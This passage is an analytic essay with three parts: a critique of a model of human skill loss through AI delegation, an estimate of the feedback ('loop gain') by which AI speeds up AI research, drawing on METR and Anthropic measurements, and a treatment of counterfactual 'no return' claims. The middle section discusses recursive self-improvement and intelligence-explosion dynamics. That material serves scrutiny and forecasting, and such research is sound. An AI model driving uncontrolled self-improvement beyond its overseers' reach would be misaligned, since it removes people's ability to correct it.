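In the equations, the threshold is at K = 1, where the autonomous state stops being stable. The figure of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people with random variation, which can push people across the boundary between the two states before K reaches 1. After 200 steps, average capability was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95.

The threshold also depends on where the population starts. The simulated people began at about H = 0.8 and D = 0.1. Without random variation, a population that starts there ends up in the dependent state if K is above about 0.75. A population that starts at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 keeps its skill until K is close to 1.

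Park and colleagues varied the rates and found a threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92 each time, which they regard as a sign of robustness. The runs show that the threshold doesn't depend on one particular choice of rates. But because every run used the same two equations, they don't test whether skill and delegation follow those equations.

GPT-4's value of 0.86 is the average of four ratios between its score and that of human experts: 0.96 on academic questions, 0.67 on short programming problems, 1.00 on the US medical licensing exam and 0.83 on the bar exam. Park and colleagues note that a lower estimate of its bar exam performance would reduce the average to 0.83, just below the threshold. They put later models well above the threshold, such as GPT-4.1 at 0.96.

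In the second equation, K controls how much of a doctor's or lawyer's work people would hand over to AI, which an exam score doesn't measure. As evidence of a link, the paper cites programmers who accepted slightly more AI suggestions after six months, and a study in which 42% of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. Neither result gives a value for γ or δ.

### What was measured and what was assumed

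| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Forgetting rate β | One decline for each of several skills, and a fit to school test scores |
| Learning rate α | The same fit, or an assumed value |
| Learning from zero skill, ε | Assumed |
| Responses to AI and to other people, γ and δ | Assumed |
| AI capability K | Exam and programming scores |
| Two stable states and a threshold | The form of the equations |

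If a skill falls by a fraction f over a time t, the forgetting rate is estimated as β = −ln(1 − f)/t. Colonoscopy doctors' detection rate fell by 21% in 12 weeks, which gives a β of 0.02 per week. Any single decline yields some value of β, so it can't test the equation, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

Some of the declines are also rough conversions. For pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill. It derives a 30% loss of spatial memory from a correlation with satellite navigation use.

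### The fit to school tests

The main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as the value of D. The fit accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.946).

This fit can't support the threshold, because K appears only in the second equation, which Park and colleagues never fitted to data. The first equation has exactly one stable value of H for any fixed D below 1, so a good fit to it is not evidence for two stable states.

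The data also end in 2022, so they include almost no use of generative AI. And having an internet connection is very different from delegating one's mathematics. Under the fitted equation, a country's score would eventually fall to about 4 points if D stayed at 0.9, but this would take more than a thousand years.

Even the high R² is less impressive than it looks, because countries' scores differ far more from one another than they change over time. The OECD's *Executive Summary* of the 2025 results lists comparable mathematics scores for 75 countries and regions. A forecast that each would repeat its 2022 score would have accounted for about 95% of the variation in 2025. That forecast covers only three years and the fit covers 19, but it shows that a model can have an R² this high without explaining any change.

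Park and colleagues also compared models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Their equation, for which they counted three parameters, scored 521. Separate straight lines scored 541 with 30 parameters, and exponential decline scored 547 with 16. But each country's curve needs a starting level, and three shared parameters can't produce both Finland's and Indonesia's, so the 15 starting levels must come from the scores. Each parameter adds about 4.6 points here, so counting the starting levels would raise the model's BIC to about 590, worse than both alternatives.

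On the OECD average, which has only seven data points, the model beat a logistic decline by 1.7 points on a similar measure, the Akaike information criterion (AIC). That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Some of this small advantage may come from extra information, because the model used the spread of smartphones and mobile internet as well as the date, while the rival curves used only the date.

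### A check against the 2025 scores

The 2025 results came out after the model was fitted, so they can be used to test it. The fitted forgetting rate is 0.004, presumably per year, although Park and colleagues give no unit. At that rate, the average score can fall from its 2018 level of 489 by at most about 2 points a year, even if students delegate all their mathematics.

According to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), average scores dropped by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022 and by another 9 points by 2025. Both falls were faster than the fitted equation can produce with any value of D, so the fitted rate can't account for most of the decline. This doesn't refute the idea that unused skills decay, because other causes, such as the pandemic, may have contributed.

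The timing is also hard to explain by steadily rising internet use. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that mathematics scores in a group of 23 member countries stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply.

Later rounds may be more relevant to AI. By 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Students who use AI for particular schoolwork tasks score lower than those who don't, but this may be because weaker students use AI more often. Researchers would need to account for this before using such scores to estimate forgetting.

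Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its two stable states or its threshold, and they call the threshold a hypothesis. They make stronger claims about recovery, which anyone can check with the first equation.

### How long recovery would take

Suppose people have lost all their skill and then stop delegating completely. With D = 0, the first equation becomes:

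dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The time it takes for capability to rise from 0 to 0.9 is

[ln((0.9 + ε)/0.1) − ln ε]/(α(1 + ε))

which is about 6.7/α when ε is 0.01. Park and colleagues instead put the timescale at around 1/(αε), or 100/α, about 15 times as long. They conclude that recovery would be orders of magnitude slower than the original loss.

People with no skill learn at the tiny rate of αε, but they learn faster as soon as they know something, so it is a mistake to treat the starting rate as the rate throughout. At first, H + ε doubles about every 0.7/α units of time, and six doublings take it from 0.01 to 0.64.

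The paper's figures disagree with each other for this reason. With α = 0.05, the paper says recovery to half of full capability takes about 2,000 time units in one place and 77.8 in another. The formula gives 92 starting from H = 0 and almost exactly 78 starting from H = 0.01.

Recovery time also depends only weakly on ε. Dividing ε by ten adds 2.3/α to it, so even a society that had lost nearly all its means of relearning would not need ten times as long to recover. The loss of skill would be an absorbing state only if both H and ε were exactly 0.

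The learning rate matters much more, and the paper uses three different values.

| Value of α | Where the paper uses it | Time from H = 0 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimates of forgetting for single skills | 6.7 sessions, weeks or months |
| 0.05 | Simulations | 135 steps |
| 0.013 | Fit to PISA scores | About 520 years, if α is per year |

At the simulation's baseline rates, recovery is no slower than loss. Full delegation takes about 150 steps to reduce capability from 0.9 to 0.01, and people need 135 steps without AI to raise it from 0 back to 0.9.

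Park and colleagues say that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. Only the learning rate fitted to PISA data gives a recovery that long, and the same fit has a very slow forgetting rate. Under that fit, if students delegated all their mathematics for ten years, the average score would fall by 4%, from 500 to about 480, and eight years without delegation would restore it. A near-total loss within a decade followed by a recovery of centuries requires combining the learning rate of national school systems with the forgetting rate of colonoscopy doctors, which is about 250 times the forgetting rate in the PISA fit.

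The fitted learning rate is also hard to interpret as the speed at which people learn. It allows a gain of at most 2.6 PISA points a year, whereas OECD researchers estimate that students around age 15 gain about 20. The fit describes how a country's average changes from one group of 15-year-olds to the next, which is a different process from a student's learning. A typical child starts school knowing almost no mathematics and reaches the average in about ten years. Matching that in the model would require an α of about 0.5 a year, and recovery from 0 to 0.9 would then take about 14 years.

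But children have teachers who already know mathematics. A society in which nobody could teach a skill might recover it far more slowly than a child learns it. To estimate how slowly, researchers would have to study the loss of teachers and teaching materials, which neither PISA scores nor the colonoscopy results measure.

### Where the irreversibility comes from

In the model, removing AI sets K to 0 but doesn't set delegation, D, to 0. Near the dependent state, a small drop in delegation decays at a rate of γK + δ. At K = 0 this rate is δ, which is still positive, so the dependent state remains stable and people in the model keep delegating to an AI that no longer exists because everyone else does.

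If everyone has lost their skill, AI has disappeared, and people do half of their tasks themselves, the second equation returns them to full delegation before they have learned much. This return is why the model's outcome is irreversible, but it makes little sense for real withdrawals. Colleagues' use of ChatGPT could not keep Italian developers using it after they lost access. In their own simulation, Park and colleagues set D to 0 when AI fails.

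Assuming that people can't delegate a larger share of tasks than AI can do (D ≤ K) is a small change to the model that would remove the problem. With the baseline rates, there are still two stable states at K = 0.5, but the dependent state disappears once K falls below about 0.35. The loss of skill still shows hysteresis, but people can reverse it by cutting back AI. The original and modified models fit the PISA scores equally well, because the fit doesn't use the delegation equation.

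Park and colleagues attribute the two stable states to three assumptions: that learning requires existing skill, that it requires practice, and that people forget what they don't use. The first equation includes all three assumptions but has only one stable state at each level of delegation. The second state appears only when falling skill leads to more delegation. The two-equation model still has both stable states even if the first assumption is dropped, so that people with no skill learn fastest.

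### From a feedback to a whole society

Each part of the loop is plausible on its own. People forget skills they don't use, and someone who is bad at a task has more reason to hand it to a machine. But Schröder and colleagues warn against inferring alternative stable states from experiments on a single feedback, because the net effect of all the system's feedbacks may still be negative. For example, some animals breed less successfully when their population is small, but showing this is not enough, because the effect has to appear in the growth of the population as a whole.

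The same applies to skill. As fewer people can do a task unaided, employers may pay more to those who can, and regulators may react to accidents. After concerns about automation, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots do more manual flying, a case that Park and colleagues cite as a model for policy. Their equations include no such response to falling skill, but their simulations suggest that one could matter. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do 40% of tasks without AI raised final capability from 0.16 to 0.53. Regulators might prevent the collapse if they tightened such rules whenever skill fell. Whether they would do so depends on politics and can't be determined from data on forgetting.

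### What would count as strong evidence

A model like this would be much more convincing if researchers measured its rates separately, in the same people and the same units. For colonoscopy, they could estimate forgetting from doctors who use the software, relearning from doctors who return after a long absence, and delegation from how often doctors accept the software's suggestions. They then couldn't choose rates just to produce a second stable state.

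They would also have to compare rival model structures on data for which those structures predict different results. In the first equation, people who stop delegating learn about 2.6 times as fast at H = 0.5 as at H = 0.1. If learning instead depended only on how much was left to learn, they would learn fastest at the start. A few months of retraining records could show which pattern is more accurate.

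Testing the delegation equation requires a different experiment. Researchers could give the same software to two groups of doctors, one fresh from unaided practice and one already used to relying on AI, and let both decide how much to use it. If the model is right and the groups start on opposite sides of the boundary, the difference in how much they use the software should grow, whereas it should shrink if there is only one stable state.

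Finally, the modellers should publish a prediction about recovery before anyone withdraws the software. They might predict that doctors whose detection rate has fallen below a stated level will regain less than half of the loss after 500 unaided procedures. Most other accounts of skill imply a fuller recovery, so a correct prediction would be strong evidence for the model in colonoscopy. If the doctors regained half or more, the model would be wrong about them, however well it fitted past test scores.

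## Measuring how strongly AI speeds up AI research

Researchers can partly test the claim that AI will speed up AI research in a runaway feedback loop, even with only one civilization to observe. Each generation of AI models helps build the next, so the loop repeats many times within one history, and researchers can try to measure how much each round speeds up research.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that the explosion may not follow, because even very capable machines could make slower and slower progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something else it needs. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence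 Explosion Microeconomics*, had already turned Good's thesis into a question about returns, meaning how much more ability a system gains by applying its existing ability to improving itself.

### Gains just above and just below 1

Loop gain measures that return. After an initial improvement of one unit, the total improvement levels off if the gain is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1.

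Gains slightly below and slightly above 1 produce similar totals at first. If the initial improvement counts as the first round, the total after five rounds is 4.1 at a gain of 0.9 and 6.1 at a gain of 1.1. After 50 rounds, the totals are 9.9 and about 1,160. General-purpose AI has been through only a few generations in which models did much of the work on their successors, so the total so far is weak evidence of whether the gain is above or below 1. Researchers have to estimate the gain from its parts instead.

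### The research equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. R is research effort, which includes both people and the machines they use. A standard model, based on the economist Charles Jones's work on innovation, is:

(dA/dt)/A = kR^λ·A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up when effort increases. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps can't start until others finish. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress 52% faster. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. With β = 0.5, doubling A cuts its growth rate by 29% if effort stays the same.

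Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that AI does all the research and that effort rises in proportion to A because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Under these assumptions, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ/β exceeds 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling of A makes growth 7% faster. If β is 0.8 instead, the ratio is 0.75 and each doubling makes growth 13% slower, so software still improves but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

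The ratio λ/β is the loop gain. In the long run, one doubling of research effort produces λ/β doublings of software efficiency, which lead to λ/β further doublings of research effort.

Even a ratio well above 1 would not make the acceleration permanent. If developers stopped using AI for research, R would drop to what human researchers can supply, and growth would immediately become slower than it was before the loop began, because the easier improvements would already have been made. People would keep the software they had, but the equation has no fold or second stable state that would sustain the growth.

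### How researchers estimate λ and β

Researchers need only the ratio λ/β to find out whether growth would accelerate. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. If both triple every year, the ratio is 1. If effort triples every year while software efficiency only doubles, the ratio is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63.

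Cunningham and colleagues collect the available growth estimates. Those for software efficiency include 3-fold a year for the main stage of training and 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year for the whole process. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown 2- to 3-fold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use 3-fold growth for both software and effort, which gives a ratio of 1.

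Researchers can't separate λ from β using a steady trend, though, and the speed of any acceleration depends on the difference between them. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is again 1.2, but each doubling of software makes growth only 3.5% faster. To separate the two, researchers would have to change research effort abruptly and measure how progress responds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power, although they acknowledge this would be expensive.

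The measurements behind the ratio are also poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. For example, one way to measure research effort on language models is to count papers on language processing, but this misses work in other areas of AI that also improved them. The resulting estimates fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

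*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a GovAI paper from September 2026, is more confident. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Dong Jing's Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of the ratio between about 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI fully automated the research and the ratio stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

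### When research runs short of chips

Historical ratios may not hold for automated research. In recent years companies have added chips along with researchers, but automation could multiply the number of researchers while the supply of chips barely changes. Automated researchers need chips to run on as well as for their experiments.

Suppose the number of chips for experiments is fixed, so research effort rises only in proportion to A^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Acceleration then requires αλ/β > 1. If α is 0.5, a λ/β ratio of 1.2 gives a loop gain of 0.6 and a ratio of 1.9 gives 0.95, so neither is enough for acceleration.

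α could also shrink as AI improves. If half the time on a project goes into thinking and half into waiting for experiments, α starts at 0.5. Infinitely fast thinking would at most double the pace, and by then α would have fallen to zero. A clever enough AI might instead get more from each experiment, or find ways to test ideas on small, cheap models. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to measure how well researchers' labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive, so nobody knows which of these effects is stronger.

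The number and quality of chips won't stay fixed for long either. AI revenue pays for more chips, and AI could help design better ones, as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* points out. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the gains of separate loops add up, so a software loop with a gain of 0.6 and a chip loop with a gain of 0.5 would together exceed 1. But chip factories take years to build, so the combined acceleration would probably start more slowly than one from software alone.

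### How close the loop is to running away

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research has reached self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if staff, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Each 2.7-fold increase in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. If the ratio λ/β is 1, the loop gain exceeds 1 when each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

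Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would therefore have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Anthropic's best model at that time, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points means productivity rose 9% with each point, which implies a loop gain of about 0.56. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

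That conclusion depends heavily on two uncertain inputs. The table shows what the same formula gives for other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, including a survey in which technical workers reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Loop gain if software efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Loop gain if it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
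| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the two highest inputs together produce a runaway loop, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower every figure in the table. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools rose 100-fold in six months.

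But 9% is an average, and the recent return could be much higher. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each would have raised productivity by 19%, and the loop gain over those eight points would be about 1.1.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thought the loop was further from running away, and estimated in September 2026 that it would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger. If he means the same quantity, the present gain would be between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the table's lowest figure. But two of the economists behind the first estimate wrote in a July note on an earlier version of their paper for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the paper's calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

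### Measurements inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The paper by Hinton and others describes the work Claude leads as work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, and puts the share five months earlier at 1%.

This share has grown strikingly, but it is not a loop gain. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one step after another, research would be only 35% faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that greater AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

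The pace of progress is more direct evidence. Anthropic publishes a technical report, called a system card, with each new model, and in the cards from that autumn it did not find a sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of 1.7 times.

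In November, outside researchers from METR gave an estimate higher than Anthropic's, partly because it included models the company had not released. They spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

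METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A single history can prove such forecasts wrong, and METR's estimate, if correct, counts against this one.

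A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show that the loop gain is above 1. If outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop with a gain of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace, which then stays at that level. With a gain of 1.1, the pace also doubles but keeps rising. One measurement can't distinguish these cases, but a few more years of measurements could if researchers also track how fast staff and computing power are growing.

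### Disputes over the speed-up

METR's estimate could easily be too high or too low. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Most of the test tasks have answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

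Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to the loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Such a technique could speed up progress even if people had invented it without help from AI. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025.

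Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public tests can't reveal how much AI speeds up its own development, so direct evidence has to come from inside companies. But Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying that the details could help others go faster. He accepted that outsiders would find it harder to check the work, and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

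Employees' impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. If that doubling were real, the formula that Cunningham and colleagues use would put the loop gain above 1 if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than the earlier one. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had already found an earlier staff survey unconvincing, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

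In their paper, Hinton and others call on governments to make companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. With these figures, outsiders could estimate the loop gain without relying on staff opinions. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research.

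### How long a high gain could last

A loop gain measured today may change as AI improves. If training a model involves two steps that use equal computing power, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half, however efficient that step becomes. Progress then accelerates for a while and stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check results cheaply, such as making models run faster, and less where each idea requires a long, expensive training run.

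The gain could also rise if AI learns to do the remaining steps. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

The gain also does not determine how quickly events would unfold. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasizes the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. At a gain of 1.1, the improvement made in each round doubles after a little over seven rounds. This doubling takes nearly two years if a round lasts three months, but only five weeks if it lasts five days.

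The research equation leaves this delay out. When λ/β is above 1, it predicts that software efficiency will become infinite on a definite date, because each doubling takes less time than the last by the same proportion. The Forethought analysis finds this kind of growth harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date. If every round needed at least a month to train and test a new model, for example, at most 12 rounds would fit into a year, and their combined improvement would be finite.

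## Reasoning about what would have happened otherwise

Anyone who claims that a point of no return has been passed is making a counterfactual claim, that people would have failed if they had tried to go back. The political scientist James Fearon observed in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers with few cases routinely test a suspected cause by imagining what would have happened without it.

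### Changing one thing

The philosopher James Woodward explains causes in terms of interventions, which are ideal changes to a single factor. In one of his examples (Woodward 2007), a barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, no storm follows, so the reading does not cause the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as "surgical" because it may affect the outcome only through the factor it changes. Giving patients a drug is not surgical if they feel better merely because they have taken a pill.

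We can reason about the effects of an intervention even if nobody can carry it out. The Moon causes the tides, although nobody can move the Moon. Likewise, we can reason about what would happen if AI were taken away from the whole world, even if nobody can do that.

But the reason for going back matters, as in the earlier example of a solar storm. A government that went back with its case records intact would be a better test than one that had lost both its records and its AI system to hackers.

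### A claim precise enough to judge

*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes six criteria for judging counterfactuals, including clarity. The claim that governments could not restore human administration ten years after handing it to AI is unclear because it specifies no country, task or standard of success. It also leaves open whether governments would be unable to go back or merely unwilling.

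A country hands decisions on disability benefits to AI in 2030. In 2040 its parliament votes, by one vote, to return them to officials within three years, and provides the money. The claim is that in 2043 officials will still make fewer than half of the decisions, or will make them less accurately than officials did in 2029.

The actors are parliament, the benefits agency, the software supplier, and the former officials. Most of the officials will have retired or found other work, and nobody will have been trained to replace them. Lawmakers may also have written rules too complicated to apply quickly without software.

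| Criterion | What it requires | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | An exact change and an exact outcome | The vote in 2040, and the share and accuracy of officials' decisions in 2043 |
| Logical consistency | Supporting assumptions that fit the change and one another | If the AI still works in 2040, it can help to train officials |
| Minimal rewriting of history | As few altered facts as possible | One member of parliament votes differently |
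| Consistency with theory | Well-established generalizations | Findings on how people learn and relearn skilled work |
| Consistency with statistics | Well-established statistical patterns | Records of how long agencies take to train staff |
| Projectability | Assumptions that also predict something observable elsewhere | Agencies that stopped training people earlier should take longer to recover |

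Logical consistency is easy to overlook. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railways, partly because inventors would have developed cars sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Similarly, a pessimist about benefits can't assume both that the AI knows every rule and that officials would have no way to learn them.

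Minimal rewriting is harder to apply to civilization as a whole. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, argues that anything that could have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy. Likewise, anything that made every government give up AI at once would probably change much else. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, defends imagining far-fetched changes because they can still reveal a cause, but agrees that they are harder to evaluate without similar cases to compare.

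The requirement to fit established theory is also hard to meet. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, objects that the social sciences have few, if any, generally accepted theories, so each school of thought can favour counterfactuals that suit it. He offers his own eight criteria as a way to weed out poor counterfactuals and does not claim that they can prove good ones.

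### One failed attempt or all of them

Lebow also warns that long chains of events are improbable. Five steps with a 50% chance each have only a 3% chance of all happening. Suppose the return to human officials also takes five steps: the next government keeps the policy, the agency finds recruits, they pass their training, the agency simplifies its procedures, and it clears the backlog. Even if each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan has only a 33% chance of success.

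A claim of no return requires every attempt to fail, which is harder to predict than the failure of one particular attempt. If six successive parliaments each made one attempt with an independent 33% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 91% of the time. Anyone defending the claim has to identify an obstacle that would defeat one attempt after another. A tight budget might last for one parliament, whereas the loss of everyone able to teach the work could last much longer.

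Levy discusses a related problem, which is that later events can return history to its earlier course. Many people treat a 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku as an important cause of escalation in Vietnam, but McGeorge Bundy, a presidential adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because anyone who missed one could expect another. In the benefits example, officials might take over the work in 2043 and lose it again in 2048, when a new government needs to save money. The claim therefore has to specify how long human administration must last to count as restored.

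People may also act differently because they can see what is coming. Levy describes Lebow's argument that without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, growing Russian power would have pushed Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and probably started a war before it was too late. The two scholars make the same small change to history and reach opposite conclusions. Levy recommends comparing such rival counterfactuals directly, by the same criteria. A software supplier that expected to lose the vote in 2040 might also act in advance, by making its records harder to transfer, while a trade union might keep former officials in practice.

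### What the QWERTY dispute could settle

Economists have debated for decades whether typewriter keyboards passed a point of no return. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that chance had locked the world into an inferior layout, QWERTY. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. The layout usually proposed as better is the one August Dvorak designed in the 1930s.

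*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) distinguishes the modest idea that the past influences the future from the much stronger idea that it locks people into choices that no longer suit them. David makes the stronger claim about the QWERTY keyboard. His claim combines a judgement about the keyboard's quality with claims about the cost of switching to another and the role of chance, and the evidence for each is different.

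Researchers can measure how well keyboard layouts perform. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the US Navy reported that output rose by about 74% after typists trained on Dvorak's keyboard. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, from Interesting Thing of the Day, reports critics' objection that Dvorak himself apparently helped oversee the Navy test.

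In a 1956 study for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, Earle Strong retrained a group of typists on Dvorak's layout. Once they had regained their old speed, he gave a similar group extra practice on QWERTY while the first group continued training. The encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that he found no advantage for Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters consider that study biased too. Researchers could still settle which layout is faster by running a new experiment that randomly assigns beginners to the two layouts.

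Records also help estimate how quickly an employer could recover the time lost to retraining. Strong's typists needed 100 hours of training to regain their old speed. If a typist did no useful work during those hours and then typed 5% faster, the employer would recover the lost time after 2,000 hours of typing. With the Navy's 74% gain, it would take only about 135 hours, so it would be surprising that so few employers switched. With no gain, the employer would never recover the time, and staying with QWERTY would be sensible.

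Attempts to switch are the most direct evidence of lock-in, but historians have to ask why each one ended. The government stayed with QWERTY in 1956 after a test showed no benefit from changing. That decision is little evidence of whether it could have changed if Dvorak's layout had been clearly better. Railways are a stronger comparison. The encyclopedia article *path dependence* explains that railway companies are reluctant to change the width of their track unless their neighbours do the same. Yet in 1886, companies in the southern United States agreed on a new width and moved a rail on thousands of miles of track within about two days.

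Records are least able to settle the role of chance, such as whether another layout would have won if a few early buyers had chosen differently. Ergoweb cites Liebowitz and Margolis as saying that several rival typewriters sold in relatively large numbers before their makers adopted QWERTY. Those sales show that QWERTY had competition, but not how close a rival came to winning. Researchers can't rerun the typewriter market to find out, as they can with a naming game.

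The dispute also shows that a choice can be irreversible without being bad. A government might be unable to abandon an AI system that makes better decisions than its officials did. But if the system works well, the government may never try to abandon it, and the lack of attempts would not be evidence that the government couldn't.

### Traces of the past and the future

Historians can often learn a great deal about an event that happened only once. The philosopher Carol Cleland's explanation is that past events leave many traces, and a few are often enough to tell rival accounts apart. Geologists infer, for example, that an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs. They have found a thin layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. They have also found quartz grains with damage typical of a violent impact, and a huge crater in Mexico of the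 right age. Volcanoes alone would not easily explain all three.

Predicting an event is harder than explaining it afterwards because many things can prevent it. After a house fire, investigators may need only a few charred wires to work out how it started. Before the fire, someone who noticed a frayed wire could not have known whether the house would burn down, since that depended on what was near the wire, whether anyone was at home and whether the sprinklers worked.

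If a government tried and failed to return to human administration in 2043, the attempt would leave evidence such as vacancy lists, training results, budgets and emails. That evidence doesn't exist yet, so anyone who claims today that a return would fail has to rely on theory and comparable cases, and the comparisons can mislead. For example, a city that takes a water service back from a private contractor can usually hire the contractor's staff, but a government that stops using AI has no such staff to hire. Real AI bans and pauses have been too short to provide the missing evidence.

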